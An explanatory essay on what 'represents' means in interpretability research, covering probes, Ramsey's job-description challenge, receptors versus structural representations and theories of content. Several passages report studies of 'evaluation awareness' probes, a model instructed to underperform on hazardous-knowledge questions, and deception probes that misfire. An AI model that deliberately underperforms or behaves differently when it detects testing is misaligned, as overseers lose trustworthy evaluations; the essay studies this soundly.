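# What representation claims in interpretability require of a theory of representation

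## What it means to say that a neural network represents something

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what a trained neural network is doing. Much of this research examines the inside of the network, and its findings are often representation claims, which are statements that some part of the network represents, or encodes, some property. The property may be the grammatical number of a noun, the truth of a sentence, or whether a conversation is a test. Philosophers have long used the word "represent" for states of minds and brains, and they still disagree about what a state must do to count as a representation. A representation claim can therefore be very strong or nearly empty, depending on how the reader understands the word.

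### Inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own list at every layer. BERT, a 2018 language model used in many of these studies, has twelve layers, and each list holds 768 numbers.

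The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer keeps a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its result to this total, and later layers take the information they use from it. In a simple example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "aardvark" after the words "New Orleans is in". That prediction depends only on the last token's residual stream at the last layer, so anything in the sentence that affects the prediction must have reached that stream by then.

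Because the layers come in a fixed order, one can cut the network at any of them and treat it as two parts. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, writes the simplest version of this cut as a pair of functions. An earlier part, E, takes an input s and produces an activation h(s). A later part, D, takes that activation and produces the output:

h(s) = E(s), and output = D(h(s))

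The later part is the consumer of the activation, the part of a system that takes in a state and acts on it. The term comes from philosophy, and David Papineau explains it in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of monkeys. One monkey produces the call, and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. They run into the trees at a leopard call, look up at an eagle call and look down at a snake call. In a network the consumer is only more arithmetic, but we can still ask what it does differently when the activation changes.

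Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle is about or how it presents things as being. On a map, the printed letters "Paris" are a vehicle and the city is their content. In a network, the vehicle might be a pattern of activations, and the content might be that the subject of a sentence is plural. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that the word "feature" blurs this distinction in interpretability, because it can mean either a direction in activation space or what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

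Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations across the inputs of a task, with one list of numbers for each input. This is sensible, because we can't learn anything about singular and plural from a single list of 768 numbers until we know how the lists for singular subjects differ from the lists for plural ones. A theory of content would explain why such a pattern has one content and not another, but according to Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, there is "still no widely accepted theory" of that kind for mental representations.

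### Three uses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" ordinarily means any internal activation, so even an untrained network has representations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a closely related sense in which any state represents whatever it carries information about. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The review does not treat this usage as a mistake, since it lets researchers study the mathematical properties of activations without first settling a philosophical dispute.

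Harding uses the word in a more demanding sense, for a state of one part of the network whose content helps to explain how the whole network performs. Suppose, as in one of Harding's examples, that BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical but wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher proposes that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This could explain the error only if BERT contains a state that classifies words as nouns or verbs and that state has misclassified "waltzes". The explanation doesn't require BERT as a whole to have a view about the word. Shea's account also deals with such "subpersonal" states, which belong to parts of a system.

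A thought or belief of the whole system is also a representation, but it takes much more to establish one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be the system's goal, its belief or merely a supposition. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for a state to count as belief-like (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), and they allow that a state can meet them to varying degrees.

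A reader can move from the machine-learning use of "represent" to the explanatory one within a single sentence. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are classifiers that take a network's activations as input. The probes were trained to tell test prompts from real-world ("deployment") prompts in Meta's open language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The abstract reports that "linear probes can separate real-world evaluation and deployment prompts ...". In the machine-learning use, the clause after the comma only repeats that the activations differ between tests and real use in a way a simple classifier can detect. But a reader can easily take it to mean that the model has a state with the content "this is a test" and that this state helps to explain its behaviour. The next sentence of the abstract suggests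 that safety evaluations "already appear artificial or inauthentic to models", which is a stronger claim, about what the whole system thinks.

The probe result alone does not justify either step. Nguyen and colleagues did hedge their claim with "suggesting", and they checked that prompt length alone separated the prompts much less well than their probe did. They also ran a test that bears on the explanatory reading. When they told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Pushing its activations along their probes' directions recovered less than 5 per cent of that loss. The model may still use the distinction in some other way, but this experiment gives little reason to think so.

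Williams and colleagues suspect that machine-learning researchers call activations "representations" because they already assume that activations encode information the network can exploit. If so, the loose use of the word tacitly assumes the stronger one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that researchers may move from the engineering sense to the philosophical one, provided they explain what representing consists in and what fixes the content.

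### "This layer represents grammatical number"

Subject-verb agreement illustrates what that condition requires. An English verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the boy goes" and "the boys go". To choose the right verb form, a model needs information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Real studies of this exist, but the following case and its numbers are invented.

A researcher records the activations of one layer of a language model as it processes many sentences, then trains a probe to predict from those activations whether the subject of each sentence is singular or plural. The probe is right on 950 of 1,000 test sentences that were not used in training. The researcher writes, "This layer represents grammatical number."

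That sentence makes up to four claims.

1. The information claim: information about the subject's number is there in the layer's activations.
2. The use claim: the model uses this information in producing its output.
3. The content claim: the state is about grammatical number, and not about something that merely tends to go along with it.
4. The role claim: the state serves as a representation in the model.

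The score of 950 supports the information claim. It shows that number is decodable, meaning that a probe of this kind can recover it from these activations. But a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed a pair of hidden coordinates through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the layer was about a hundred units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly.

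A probe's score cannot establish the use claim, because the probe is a consumer that the researcher built. The model's own consumer is its later layers, which may not use what the probe picks up. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if a probe can extract it but the model does not rely on it. They note that a model cannot use a property that is not extractable, so the information claim is necessary for the use claim but not sufficient. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, broke the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, into simpler components. They found that more of these components marked plural nouns than affected the verb when altered.

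The content claim can fail even if the model does use the information. In a sentence from Lasri and colleagues, "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies," the subject is singular, but the last noun before the verb is plural. Suppose that the last noun has the same grammatical number as the subject in 950 of the 1,000 test sentences, but not in the other 50. A layer that registered only the last noun's number would let a probe for the subject's number get exactly 950 right. The later layers might even use that state to determine the verb form, which would usually be correct. The total score does not show which 50 sentences the probe got wrong, and one would need to know that to detect the failure.

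Even a probe with perfect accuracy may be detecting something other than the property it was trained to identify. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100 per cent accuracy at one layer, but differences in task format accounted for all of that accuracy.

The role claim is the hardest of the four to pin down. The current in a doorbell wire carries the information that someone is at the door, and the chime depends on it, but few people would say that the wire represents a visitor, since it only passes an effect along. The state in the language model might do no more than this, even if it carries information about number, affects the verb and follows the subject rather than the last noun. The philosopher William Ramsey's job-description challenge is to say what more a state would have to do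 to count as a representation. Harding's three criteria (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) are one attempt to make the matter testable. The probe's 50 errors are of little help here, because the layer may have misrepresented the subject in those sentences or the probe may have misread the layer.

### Labels that people act on

Overstating what a layer does with plural nouns does little harm, but overstatement matters more with labels such as "truth" or "belief". Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that lets a language model interview job candidates and explain its recommendations. The company would want to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones, and a readout labelled "truth" or "belief" appears to show this. Developers also hope to use probes to detect when a model is deceiving its users.

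To apply the label "deception" is to make a claim about the whole system. On the standard philosophical definition, which Williams and colleagues set out, to deceive is to cause a false belief in someone intentionally, and to lie is to assert something one does not believe. Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is sharply disputed. A model can also produce a false statement in a joke, in a story or by mistake. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a deception probe that sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and calls for probes that can tell worrying behaviour from harmless role-play. A probe for truth does not solve this problem. As *AgentDecept* (2026) explains, factual truth is a different target from deception, which depends on what the system observed, what it represented and the context in which it spoke. When a deception probe raises an alarm, Barez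 and colleagues advise using targeted interventions to find out whether the alarm is false.

A probe's label can imply more than the evidence supports, as research on "evaluation awareness", the label Nguyen and colleagues used, illustrates. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on a smaller Llama model in what she describes as the standard way, using benchmark questions as examples of testing and ordinary user requests as examples of deployment. She then rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark layouts, such as multiple-choice questions. The probe classed 94.5 per cent of these as evaluations, but none of the evaluation prompts written in conversational form. When she trained a new probe on data in which layout did not indicate whether a prompt was an evaluation, the false alarm rate fell to 7.2 per cent. Her probes and data differ from those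 of Nguyen and colleagues, so this does not overturn their result, but it shows that a probe can be labelled "evaluation awareness" when it is detecting multiple-choice layouts. Devbunova warns that using such probes in governance rules may lead to systematic overestimates of how much models know about their own situation.

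## Ramsey's job-description challenge

The researcher who trains a probe chooses its label, such as "evaluation awareness", but the label doesn't establish that the state it names functions as a representation. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) raised this question about cognitive science, whose theories had relied on inner representations since the 1950s. He first encountered the problem in the mid-1980s as a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, where researchers were building connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks. When he asked how the nodes and connections in these models functioned as representations, people often shrugged and asked what else they could be doing.

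Ramsey compares "representation" in newer theories of the mind to the celestial spheres in early Copernican astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the stars circled the Earth every day, and a solid sphere explained why they kept their places relative to one another. Once Copernicus proposed that the Earth turned instead, the stars could stand still in empty space and no sphere was needed to hold them in place, but he and others kept the spheres anyway. Ramsey thinks researchers have likewise carried "representation" over from older theories, where it explained something, into newer ones, where it mostly does not. He does not infer that the newer theories are false, because researchers may describe a mechanism well and still give one of its parts the wrong name.

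### What the challenge asks

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the book's first chapter, Ramsey treats a representation as something defined by the job it does, like a hammer or a doorstop. Driftwood that happens to lie in the shape of a map on a deserted beach represents nothing until someone uses it to find their way. In everyday cases like this one, a person uses the representation, but there is nobody inside a brain or a computer to do so. Imagining a small interpreter there doesn't help, because the interpreter would need representations of its own. Anyone who says that an inner state represents something therefore faces the job-description challenge, which is to explain what job the state does in a mechanism with no interpreter inside.

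Ramsey illustrates the challenge with a pump. Suppose a biologist posits a structure in some organic process and calls it a pump. Asked how it works as a pump, the biologist says only that it absorbs a chemical compound. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so the biologist has described something more like a sponge, despite calling it a pump. A representation claim can go wrong in the same way. If a researcher says that a state represents danger, but explains only that danger causes the state and the state causes running, the researcher has described a link in a causal chain without explaining how the state serves as a representation.

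The account must also connect the state's job with its content. Ramsey requires that the content be "in some way pertinent to how it is used", but deliberately doesn't specify in what way. On several theories, a state's content depends on its history or its links with things outside the head, and it is hard to see how either could influence what the state does now. Some philosophers therefore require only that a state's effects make sense given its content. For example, someone who believes that if P then Q, and then comes to believe P, will come to believe Q. The contents of these beliefs make the transition reasonable, even if only their physical properties cause it.

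Ramsey uses an example to show why scientists should care whether a technical term fits the everyday idea of representation. A theorist announces a representational theory of disease, in which the "representations" are viruses and bacteria. These explain the illnesses as infectious agents, and calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation. People who posit representations also usually assume that they can explain some errors as the result of false representations, but they can't if the states they posit are of a kind that cannot be false.

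A loose definition of representation avoids the question of whether a system has representations. Ramsey cites the psychologist Roitblat, who defined a representation as any internal change caused by experience and concluded that its existence should rarely be disputed. The machine-learning habit of calling every activation a representation avoids the question in the same way, which is harmless as long as nobody draws the stronger conclusions from it. Stricter definitions have also counted too many things as representations. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, held that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey points out that this definition would wrongly make a cold beer designate his lunch, since his digestion sometimes takes in a beer and what it does next depends on what else he has eaten.

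For this reason Ramsey offers no definition of his own. He proposes to look at how a supposed representation operates and then ask whether we would recognise its role as representational, which he admits is a judgement call. He sets aside the questions of whether we can describe a physical thing in representational terms and whether we must, because both have trivial answers. We always can, since we can say that a rock believes it ought to keep still, and we never strictly have to, since we can always describe the same thing in the language of physics. The challenge is to say what the representational description helps to explain.

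### The compass, and which question comes first

A theory of what gives a state its content does not by itself answer Ramsey's challenge, which is to explain how the state functions as a representation. Ramsey illustrates the difference with a compass. The needle's position depends lawfully on magnetic north, and this dependence gives the needle its content. But the compass serves as a representation because its needle informs somebody about directions. Someone who understood how the needle depends on magnetic north, but didn't know that travellers consult it, would know where the content comes from without knowing how the compass functions as a representation.

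Ramsey concedes that the example has a weakness. The user of a compass is a person with a mind, and a theory of the mind cannot put another person inside the mind. Still, the compass shows that one can answer the question about content without answering the question about function.

Ramsey thinks that scientists need to know how a state functions as a representation much sooner than they need to know how it got its content. Once a researcher has shown how the state serves as a representation, the explanation can stand, though incomplete, while philosophers work out the source of its content. Until then, the researcher has given no reason to think that the explanation involves representations at all, and a theory of content would have nothing to apply to.

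The order can't be quite as strict as this suggests, because meeting the challenge requires explaining how a state's content bears on what the state does. A researcher needs at least a working guess at the content to do that. For the layer that seems to represent grammatical number, the researcher can postpone the question of what ultimately makes a pattern of activations mean "plural", but still has to ask whether the later layers use the state as information about the subject or about the nearest noun, because these would be different jobs.

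Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, describes two demands, one for content and one for function. Philosophers have several principled proposals for meeting the first, but when Ramsey wrote, they had little to offer for the second beyond brief remarks about "standing in". The usual method since then has been analogy. If an inner state works much like a map or a scale model, we can say that it represents by working as one. An analogy can also count against a claim that something represents. If a part works like a battery, saying that it represents how much longer a process can run adds nothing, and may lead researchers to study how the part encodes content when they should be asking how it stores energy.

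### Two roles that pass

Ramsey finds his successful cases in the classical computational theory of cognition, which treats thinking as manipulating symbols, as a computer program does. In the third chapter, *Two notions of representation in the classical computational framework*, he identifies two notions that play a real explanatory role in this theory.

One is input-output representation. A classical theorist explains an ability as a computation, and then explains that computation by dividing it into smaller ones. For example, a machine that multiplies by repeated addition needs a part that takes in states that stand for numbers and puts out a state that stands for their sum. If those states stood for nothing, the part would not be adding, and we would have no explanation of how the machine multiplies. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, gives the general form of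 the argument. Computations by their nature take in and produce representations, and their steps are often computations themselves. A theory of this type therefore needs representations inside the system as well as at its edges.

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, objects that this misunderstands why theorists divide a task up. They do so to reach parts so simple that they no longer deal with the subject matter of the whole task, since otherwise each part would need the ability the theorist wants to explain. The parts of a system that recognises faces may indeed have nothing to do with faces. But they might still represent something simpler, such as a difference in brightness, so the objection shows only that we cannot infer what the parts represent from what the whole system does.

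The other notion is structural representation, which Ramsey calls "S-representation". A structural representation represents its target as a map does, because relations among its parts mirror relations in the target. One of Ramsey's examples is a system that uses a model of a family tree to work out how people are related. In another version, meaningless symbols replace the names, and the system could trace the links between them without understanding any of them. But to explain why its answers about cousins and aunts are right, we have to take each symbol to stand for a person and each link for a family tie. Otherwise, as Sprevak puts the argument, it would be a mystery why examining an internal model should help anyone succeed in the world.

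Ramsey also describes toy cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend. One has a groove inside it shaped like the bend. As the car moves forward, a small rudder follows the groove and turns the front wheels, so the car takes the curve correctly without a driver. Another car has rods that, when pushed inwards, turn the steering wheel in the opposite direction. Ramsey holds that the groove stands in for the road, because the car uses the groove's shape to follow the shape of the road, while the rods only react to whatever pushes them.

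### Receptors and relays

The rods are receptors, which are states that people call representations because they respond reliably to some condition. Neuroscientists posit many of these. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond most strongly to small, dark, moving dots, and called them bug detectors. Other researchers have reported detectors for edges, faces and places. In the fourth chapter, *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey argues that the notion is of no use to cognitive science.

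Ramsey objects that reliable response is far too common to count as representation. Morgan sets out Ramsey's case with the examples of antibodies, the metal strips in thermostats and the infrared sensors in automatic taps. The sensor turns the water on, as the handle does on an ordinary tap. We can understand how the automatic tap works just as well without saying that it "recognises" our hands. A state like the sensor's is a causal relay, because it passes an effect along and doesn't stand in for anything.

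The best defence of receptors that Ramsey can find comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who argued that a receptor becomes a representation when a system recruits it for what it indicates. Facchin writes the idea of indication as a comparison of probabilities. Leaving out a refinement, a state V indicates a condition T when:

P(T | V) > P(T)

The condition T is more likely given the state V than it would be otherwise. Dretske adds that the system must have come to use V because V indicates T. Natural selection or learning can bring this about, and many philosophers also accept deliberate design. This requirement rules out many indicators, such as a broken window, which indicates that something has hit it but which no system has come to use for anything.

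The firing pin of a gun meets both of Dretske's conditions, but nobody supposes that it represents the trigger. The trigger is more likely to have moved if the pin is touching the cartridge than if it is not, and gunsmiths put the pin there for that reason. Ramsey makes the same point about a tree. Its shadow depends on the position of the sun, and a gardener may plant it in a certain spot so that there will be shade at a certain hour. The gardener is using the dependence, but only to keep cool. If the gardener read the time from the shadow, as on a sundial, the shadow would have a representational job, even though it would depend on the sun in the same way.

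The imaginary layer from the grammatical-number example would easily meet Dretske's conditions. If half the subjects are plural and the probe's errors fall equally on singular and plural sentences, the probability that the subject is plural rises from 0.5 to 0.95 once the probe classes the activation as plural. If training also led the later layers to use this state because it correlates with the subject's number, then training has recruited the state for what it indicates. By Ramsey's argument, the layer has so far done no more than the firing pin does.

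If we accept the layer's state as a representation on these grounds, we have to accept firing pins and thermostat strips too. Ramsey named this problem pan-representationalism in 1995. If every reliable response counts as a representation, saying that a system uses representations no longer distinguishes it from other mechanisms. Ramsey complains that a purely mechanical account of a mental ability has become almost inconceivable, because any account will mention inner states that respond to particular inputs, and readers will immediately call those states representations. He wants the representational theory of mind to be an interesting empirical claim that could turn out false.

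Ramsey thinks the fourth notion, tacit representation, also fails the challenge. On this notion, the whole working structure of a system does the representing. For example, someone might say that a network's connection strengths encode its knowledge of grammar, without pointing to any part that stands for a particular rule. Ramsey thinks this confuses representation with disposition. The connections dispose the network to produce certain outputs, but many physical structures give things dispositions without representing anything.

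Morgan replies that this relies on a misleading picture of explicit representation, which David Kirsh called the "bewitching image of a word printed on a page". Even in an ordinary computer, a symbol may be scattered across the memory, and it is a definite symbol only because of how the processor reads it. So we shouldn't dismiss something as a representation merely because it is spread out. But a defender of tacit representation would still need to find a mechanism in the network that reads the scattered parts as one item, as the processor does. The network's grammatical behavior is not enough to show that it contains such a mechanism.

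### What follows for connectionist networks

Ramsey believes that connectionist theories rely mostly on receptor and tacit representation. A good test case is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the 1980s to pronounce written English. It took in seven letters at a time and produced a code for the sound of the middle one. Its best-known version had 80 hidden units between input and output. When researchers compared the patterns of activity across these units, the patterns for vowels fell into one group and those for consonants into another. Ramsey includes a plot of the hidden units' response profile in his chapter on receptors.

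So far we know only that certain letters reliably produce certain patterns in NETtalk's hidden units, and that the output units respond to those patterns. By Ramsey's argument, this makes the hidden units receptors, and we lose nothing if we stop saying that they represent vowels and consonants, however natural that seems. We could still explain how NETtalk pronounces English. If many current theories of the brain posit nothing more than receptors, he concludes, then psychology has been drifting back towards behaviourism, since some behaviourists, such as Clark Hull, also allowed inner states that link a stimulus to a response. And if those theories are true, they also threaten our everyday assumption that people have beliefs, since beliefs are representations if anything is.

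Several philosophers have replied that Ramsey puts connectionist networks in the wrong category. Morgan reports an argument by Garzón and Rodriguez, who point to the distances between a network's patterns of hidden activity. After training, these distances reflect relations among the things the network has learned to classify. Two similar vowels, for example, might produce patterns that are closer together than those for a vowel and a consonant. Paul and Patricia Churchland drew the same conclusion, and spoke of a literal isomorphism between distances in the network and similarities in the world. If these philosophers are right, a trained network contains something like a map.

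Morgan thinks Ramsey might answer that such a structure is only latent in the network's dispositions. Morgan objects that a model can work like its target without looking like it. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a machine of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like a tide.

This defence is less secure for NETtalk than for the tide predictor. People ran Kelvin's machine and read off a tide, so they plainly used the relations among its parts. With NETtalk, the researchers themselves calculated the distances between patterns. The output units might depend on those distances, or each pattern might produce the right sound regardless of its distance from the others. We cannot tell which from a plot of clusters, just as we cannot tell from a probe's score whether the model uses what the probe found.

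Other networks are better candidates for containing representations in Ramsey's sense. Morgan describes work by Oron Shagrir on models of how the brain controls the eyes. In these models, the network's activity can settle at any point along a line, and its place on the line tracks the eyes' current position. Ramsey accepts that some connectionist theories posit structural representations, but he regards them as exceptions. Morgan answers that networks of this general type are central to computational neuroscience. So to decide whether a given network contains representations in Ramsey's sense, we have to examine the particular state and what the rest of the system does with it.

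### Is a receptor a very simple map?

Under Ramsey's scheme, receptors fail the job-description challenge and structural representations pass it. The most damaging criticism of the scheme is Morgan's argument that there is no line between the two.

The argument begins with a difficulty for maps. Philosophers often explain the likeness between a map and its territory as a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations. Suppose that f assigns a state of the map to each item in the target. The mapping preserves a relation R if there is some relation S on the map such that:

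whenever R(a, b) holds in the target, S(f(a), f(b)) holds on the map

Such mappings are everywhere if one ignores enough detail. A map of the New York subway might match the connections among some group of neurons in a passenger's brain, but it doesn't represent them. Morgan therefore adopts an account by the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, which also requires that causal links with the target sustain the match and that the system use the match to guide its behaviour towards that target.

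Receptors meet these conditions too. Fruit flies have neurons whose activity varies in proportion to the temperature, which helps them avoid extreme heat. Each temperature has its own level of activity, so the order of the levels preserves the order of the temperatures. Temperature causes this match, and the fly's behaviour depends on the match. Even a detector that is only ever on or off preserves a relation between two conditions. Morgan compares a car's oil light with its fuel gauge. The light makes fewer distinctions, but it is just as much a measuring instrument. Any reliable receptor involves a homomorphism, so Gallistel's account of structural representation and Dretske's account of receptors are equivalent.

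Biological clocks support Morgan's case. Most organisms have clocks with a period of about 24 hours, which match the Earth's rotation, respond to daylight and help to time behaviour. Gallistel and Dretske both count these clocks as representations. A Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived in darkness for millions of years has a clock with a period of 47 hours. That clock matches no cycle outside the fish, and neither account counts it as a representation.

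Ramsey answers the comparison with instruments by arguing that an oil light informs a driver, who can interpret it. Without the driver, only a causal process is left, whereas the car with the groove can exploit the groove's shape without an interpreter. Morgan replies that this assumes the distinction in dispute, because a mechanism can exploit a simple match without an interpreter just as it can exploit a complicated one. The tree is also a problem for Ramsey's distinction, because the length of its shadow is homomorphic to the height of the sun. If using the shadow for shade is a counterexample to receptors, it should also be a counterexample to structural representations. Requiring the system to use the state to guide its behaviour towards the thing represented would exclude this case, but Dretske already required that. Ramsey could appeal to a difference of degree, since a road map preserves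 many more relations than an oil light does, but this would not tell us where representation begins.

Facchin agrees with Morgan that receptors and structural representations share a functional profile, but draws the opposite conclusion. Morgan thinks both can be representations, though neither is distinctively mental, since plants also have biological clocks. Ramsey has told Morgan that plant clocks might count as representations. Memory and imagination work when their object is absent, and Morgan thinks explaining them will take a richer idea of representation than either notion supplies. Ward (2026) makes a related demand, that states that direct action be independent of any particular behaviour.

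Facchin argues that at least some receptors satisfy even Paweł Gładziejewski's account of structural representation, which looks like the most demanding one available. Facchin concludes that, since receptors are only causal relays, structural representations are too. Artiga (2026) also doubts that the structural notion meets Ramsey's challenge.

Facchin's conclusion depends on the premise that receptors fail the challenge, which Morgan does not accept. Which of them a reader sides with will depend on whether the reader is more confident that firing pins don't represent or that maps do. Their shared finding still undermines a popular shortcut. Researchers can show that the geometry of a network's activations mirrors that of some domain and guides the output without showing that the network contains anything more than receptors.

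### From the challenge to elimination

Sprevak grants that Ramsey has shown something important, that a state can satisfy Dretske's conditions without being a representation. But he doubts it follows that much of cognitive science posits no representations. Being a receptor may not make a state a representation, but the state may also have a wider role that does. For example, researchers treat the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges as part of a larger model of the scene, and they explain an animal's success by supposing that activity in these cells stands in for edges in the world. Ramsey accepts the same form of explanation for the family tree. Morgan similarly points out that a weather report still informs someone about the chance of rain even if they use it only to decide whether to take an umbrella.

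Sprevak also thinks Ramsey ties the structural role too closely to one theory of content. A system may reason with a model that shares its target's structure, but the shared structure need not be what gives the model its content. The letters in Sprevak's car registration have the same structure as the letters in his dog's name, and neither represents the other. A crude map of the United Kingdom can represent the country even if its structure doesn't match. If we separate role from content, as Ramsey recommends, a receptor can get its content from a causal link and its role from the larger model it belongs to.

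Ramsey can still reply that researchers have to show that the larger model exists. If they merely assume that edge-detecting cells belong to a model of the scene, they have assumed what they need to demonstrate to meet the challenge. That reply seems right, but it shows only that a receptor story does not prove that a state represents something. In the book, Ramsey draws the stronger conclusion that such a state represents nothing.

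Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, tries to rescue the receptor notion by adding a background condition. On this "Organism-Receptor" account, scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems that they construe as organisms. This allows a frog's bug detector to represent but rules out a gun's firing pin. Akagi argues that the account makes sense of scientific practice, since scientists do reject the absurd cases that Ramsey holds against them, but concedes that it raises worries of its own. One problem is that the added condition does not change the receptor's job. A relay could do the same thing in a frog and in a machine, but only the frog's would count as a representation. The condition is especially awkward for a language model, because whether one of its states represented anything would depend on whether researchers thought of the model as something like an organism,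 and no measurement of its activations could settle that.

### What the challenge still demands

Morgan, Facchin, Sprevak and Akagi all dispute some part of Ramsey's classification, but all four treat his question as needing an answer. To answer it, an interpretability researcher needs to show more than that a state responds to a property and affects the output, because a firing pin does both without representing anything.

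A researcher who reports that a layer represents grammatical number should be able to say which pattern of activations represents it, which later part of the model uses that pattern, what that part does with it, and how this depends on the pattern being about number. Calling the pattern a representation should also explain something that saying it responds to number would not. If plural subjects produce a certain state, the state makes a plural verb more likely, and there is nothing further to explain, then the causal description is already complete.

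Suppose instead that the model used the same state to choose the verb, to choose between "he" and "they" two sentences later, and to answer whether one boy or several had gone to the movies. Suppose too that whenever the state didn't match the subject's number, all three outputs were wrong in the same way. The hypothesis that the state stands for the subject's number would then connect successes and failures that otherwise look unrelated, which is the sort of explanatory benefit Ramsey has in mind. A sceptic could still call the state a relay with several outputs, and Ramsey's method leaves that dispute to judgement. Harding's three criteria are meant to replace some of that judgement with tests.

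## Theories of content and the different answers they give

Anyone who claims that a state works as a representation needs a working guess about what it represents, and in the grammatical-number example several guesses fit. Suppose the state is a direction in one layer's activation space, which is a fixed weighted sum of that layer's activations. When the sum is high, usually the subject of the sentence is plural, the noun nearest the verb is plural, and the model is about to produce a plural verb. These three occur together in most text, so a probe trained on ordinary sentences could be labeled with any of them.

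### One direction, three possible meanings

The three properties come apart when another noun stands between the subject and the verb, or when the model makes a mistake.

| Sentence, ending with the model's next word | Subject | Nearest noun | Verb form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet is | singular | singular | singular |
| The keys to the cabinet are | plural | singular | plural |
| The keys to the cabinet is | plural | singular | singular |
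| The keys to the cabinet fell | plural | singular | same for both |

People sometimes write "the keys to the cabinet is" as well. Suppose that when the model does so, the sum is low, and the low value leads the later layers to choose "is". If a low value means that the subject is singular, the layer has misrepresented the sentence. If it means that the nearest noun is singular, the representation is correct, and the error arises in later layers that use this noun to choose the verb. If it means that a singular verb comes next, the representation is also correct, because "is" does come next. All three descriptions fit the same activations and output.

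The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its usual name, the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with someone who sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. We want to say that the person's inner state means "dog" and is false on this occasion. But foxes can cause the state too, so we need a reason not to say that it means "dog or fox" and is true. Similarly, a low value in the model might mean "the subject is singular or the nearest noun is". If we keep expanding the content to include each apparent error, it will fit every activation, but then the state can never be wrong.

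The problem also arises along a single causal chain. Light from the dog produces a pattern on the retina before it affects the brain, so the brain state might mean that pattern rather than the dog. In a language model, the chain runs from the word "keys" through a token and the activations of earlier layers. A theory of content should explain why the state means one link in the chain rather than another. According to the encyclopedia, no existing solution is generally accepted.

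### Information and causes

On the crudest causal theory, a state represents cats if and only if a cat causes it every time it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Joan, who sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. Because a fox caused her belief, the theory implies that beliefs of this kind mean something like "a cat or a small fox" and that Joan has made no mistake.

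Fred Dretske built his theory on information. In its revised form, a state R indicates a condition C if C really obtains and:

P(C | R, background conditions) = 1

Requiring certainty is stricter than comparing probabilities, as Facchin's version of indication does, and it separates the candidates. If the direction matches the subject's number in 95 per cent of sentences and the nearest noun's number in all of them, it indicates only the nearest noun's number. A researcher can establish this by counting, without knowing how the model was trained. But requiring certainty favours whatever lies closest to the state, such as the exact tokens in the sentence. It also makes error impossible, because a state cannot indicate something that isn't so.

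One way to allow for errors is to count as a state's content only what causes the state in normal conditions. A tree's rings give its age only if the weather has been normal, since a very bad season may leave no ring. For grammatical number, if we treat sentences without an intervening noun as normal, the subject is usually the nearest noun, so we exclude the cases that could show whether the state represents the subject's number or the nearest noun's.

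Dretske's own solution was a learning period, in which a teacher trains a pupil to produce the state for dogs and to withhold it for foxes and stuffed dogs. Once training ends, any fox that triggers the state does so falsely. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning ends. That objection is weaker for a language model, because developers freeze its weights at a definite time. Fodor also objected that if a fox would have triggered the state just before the end of training, the state the pupil learned may mean "dog or fox". This objection still applies to language models, since a model that writes "the keys to the cabinet is" after training would probably have written it at the last training step too.

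Appealing to the teacher's intention that the pupil learn "dog" explains the content of one mind by the content of another, which a general theory cannot do. Someone who wants to explain only language models could accept such an explanation, as we accept that people's conventions make "%" mean "per cent". But developers' intentions can't explain what a particular direction in one of a model's layers represents, because developers intend the model to predict text and have no intentions about that direction.

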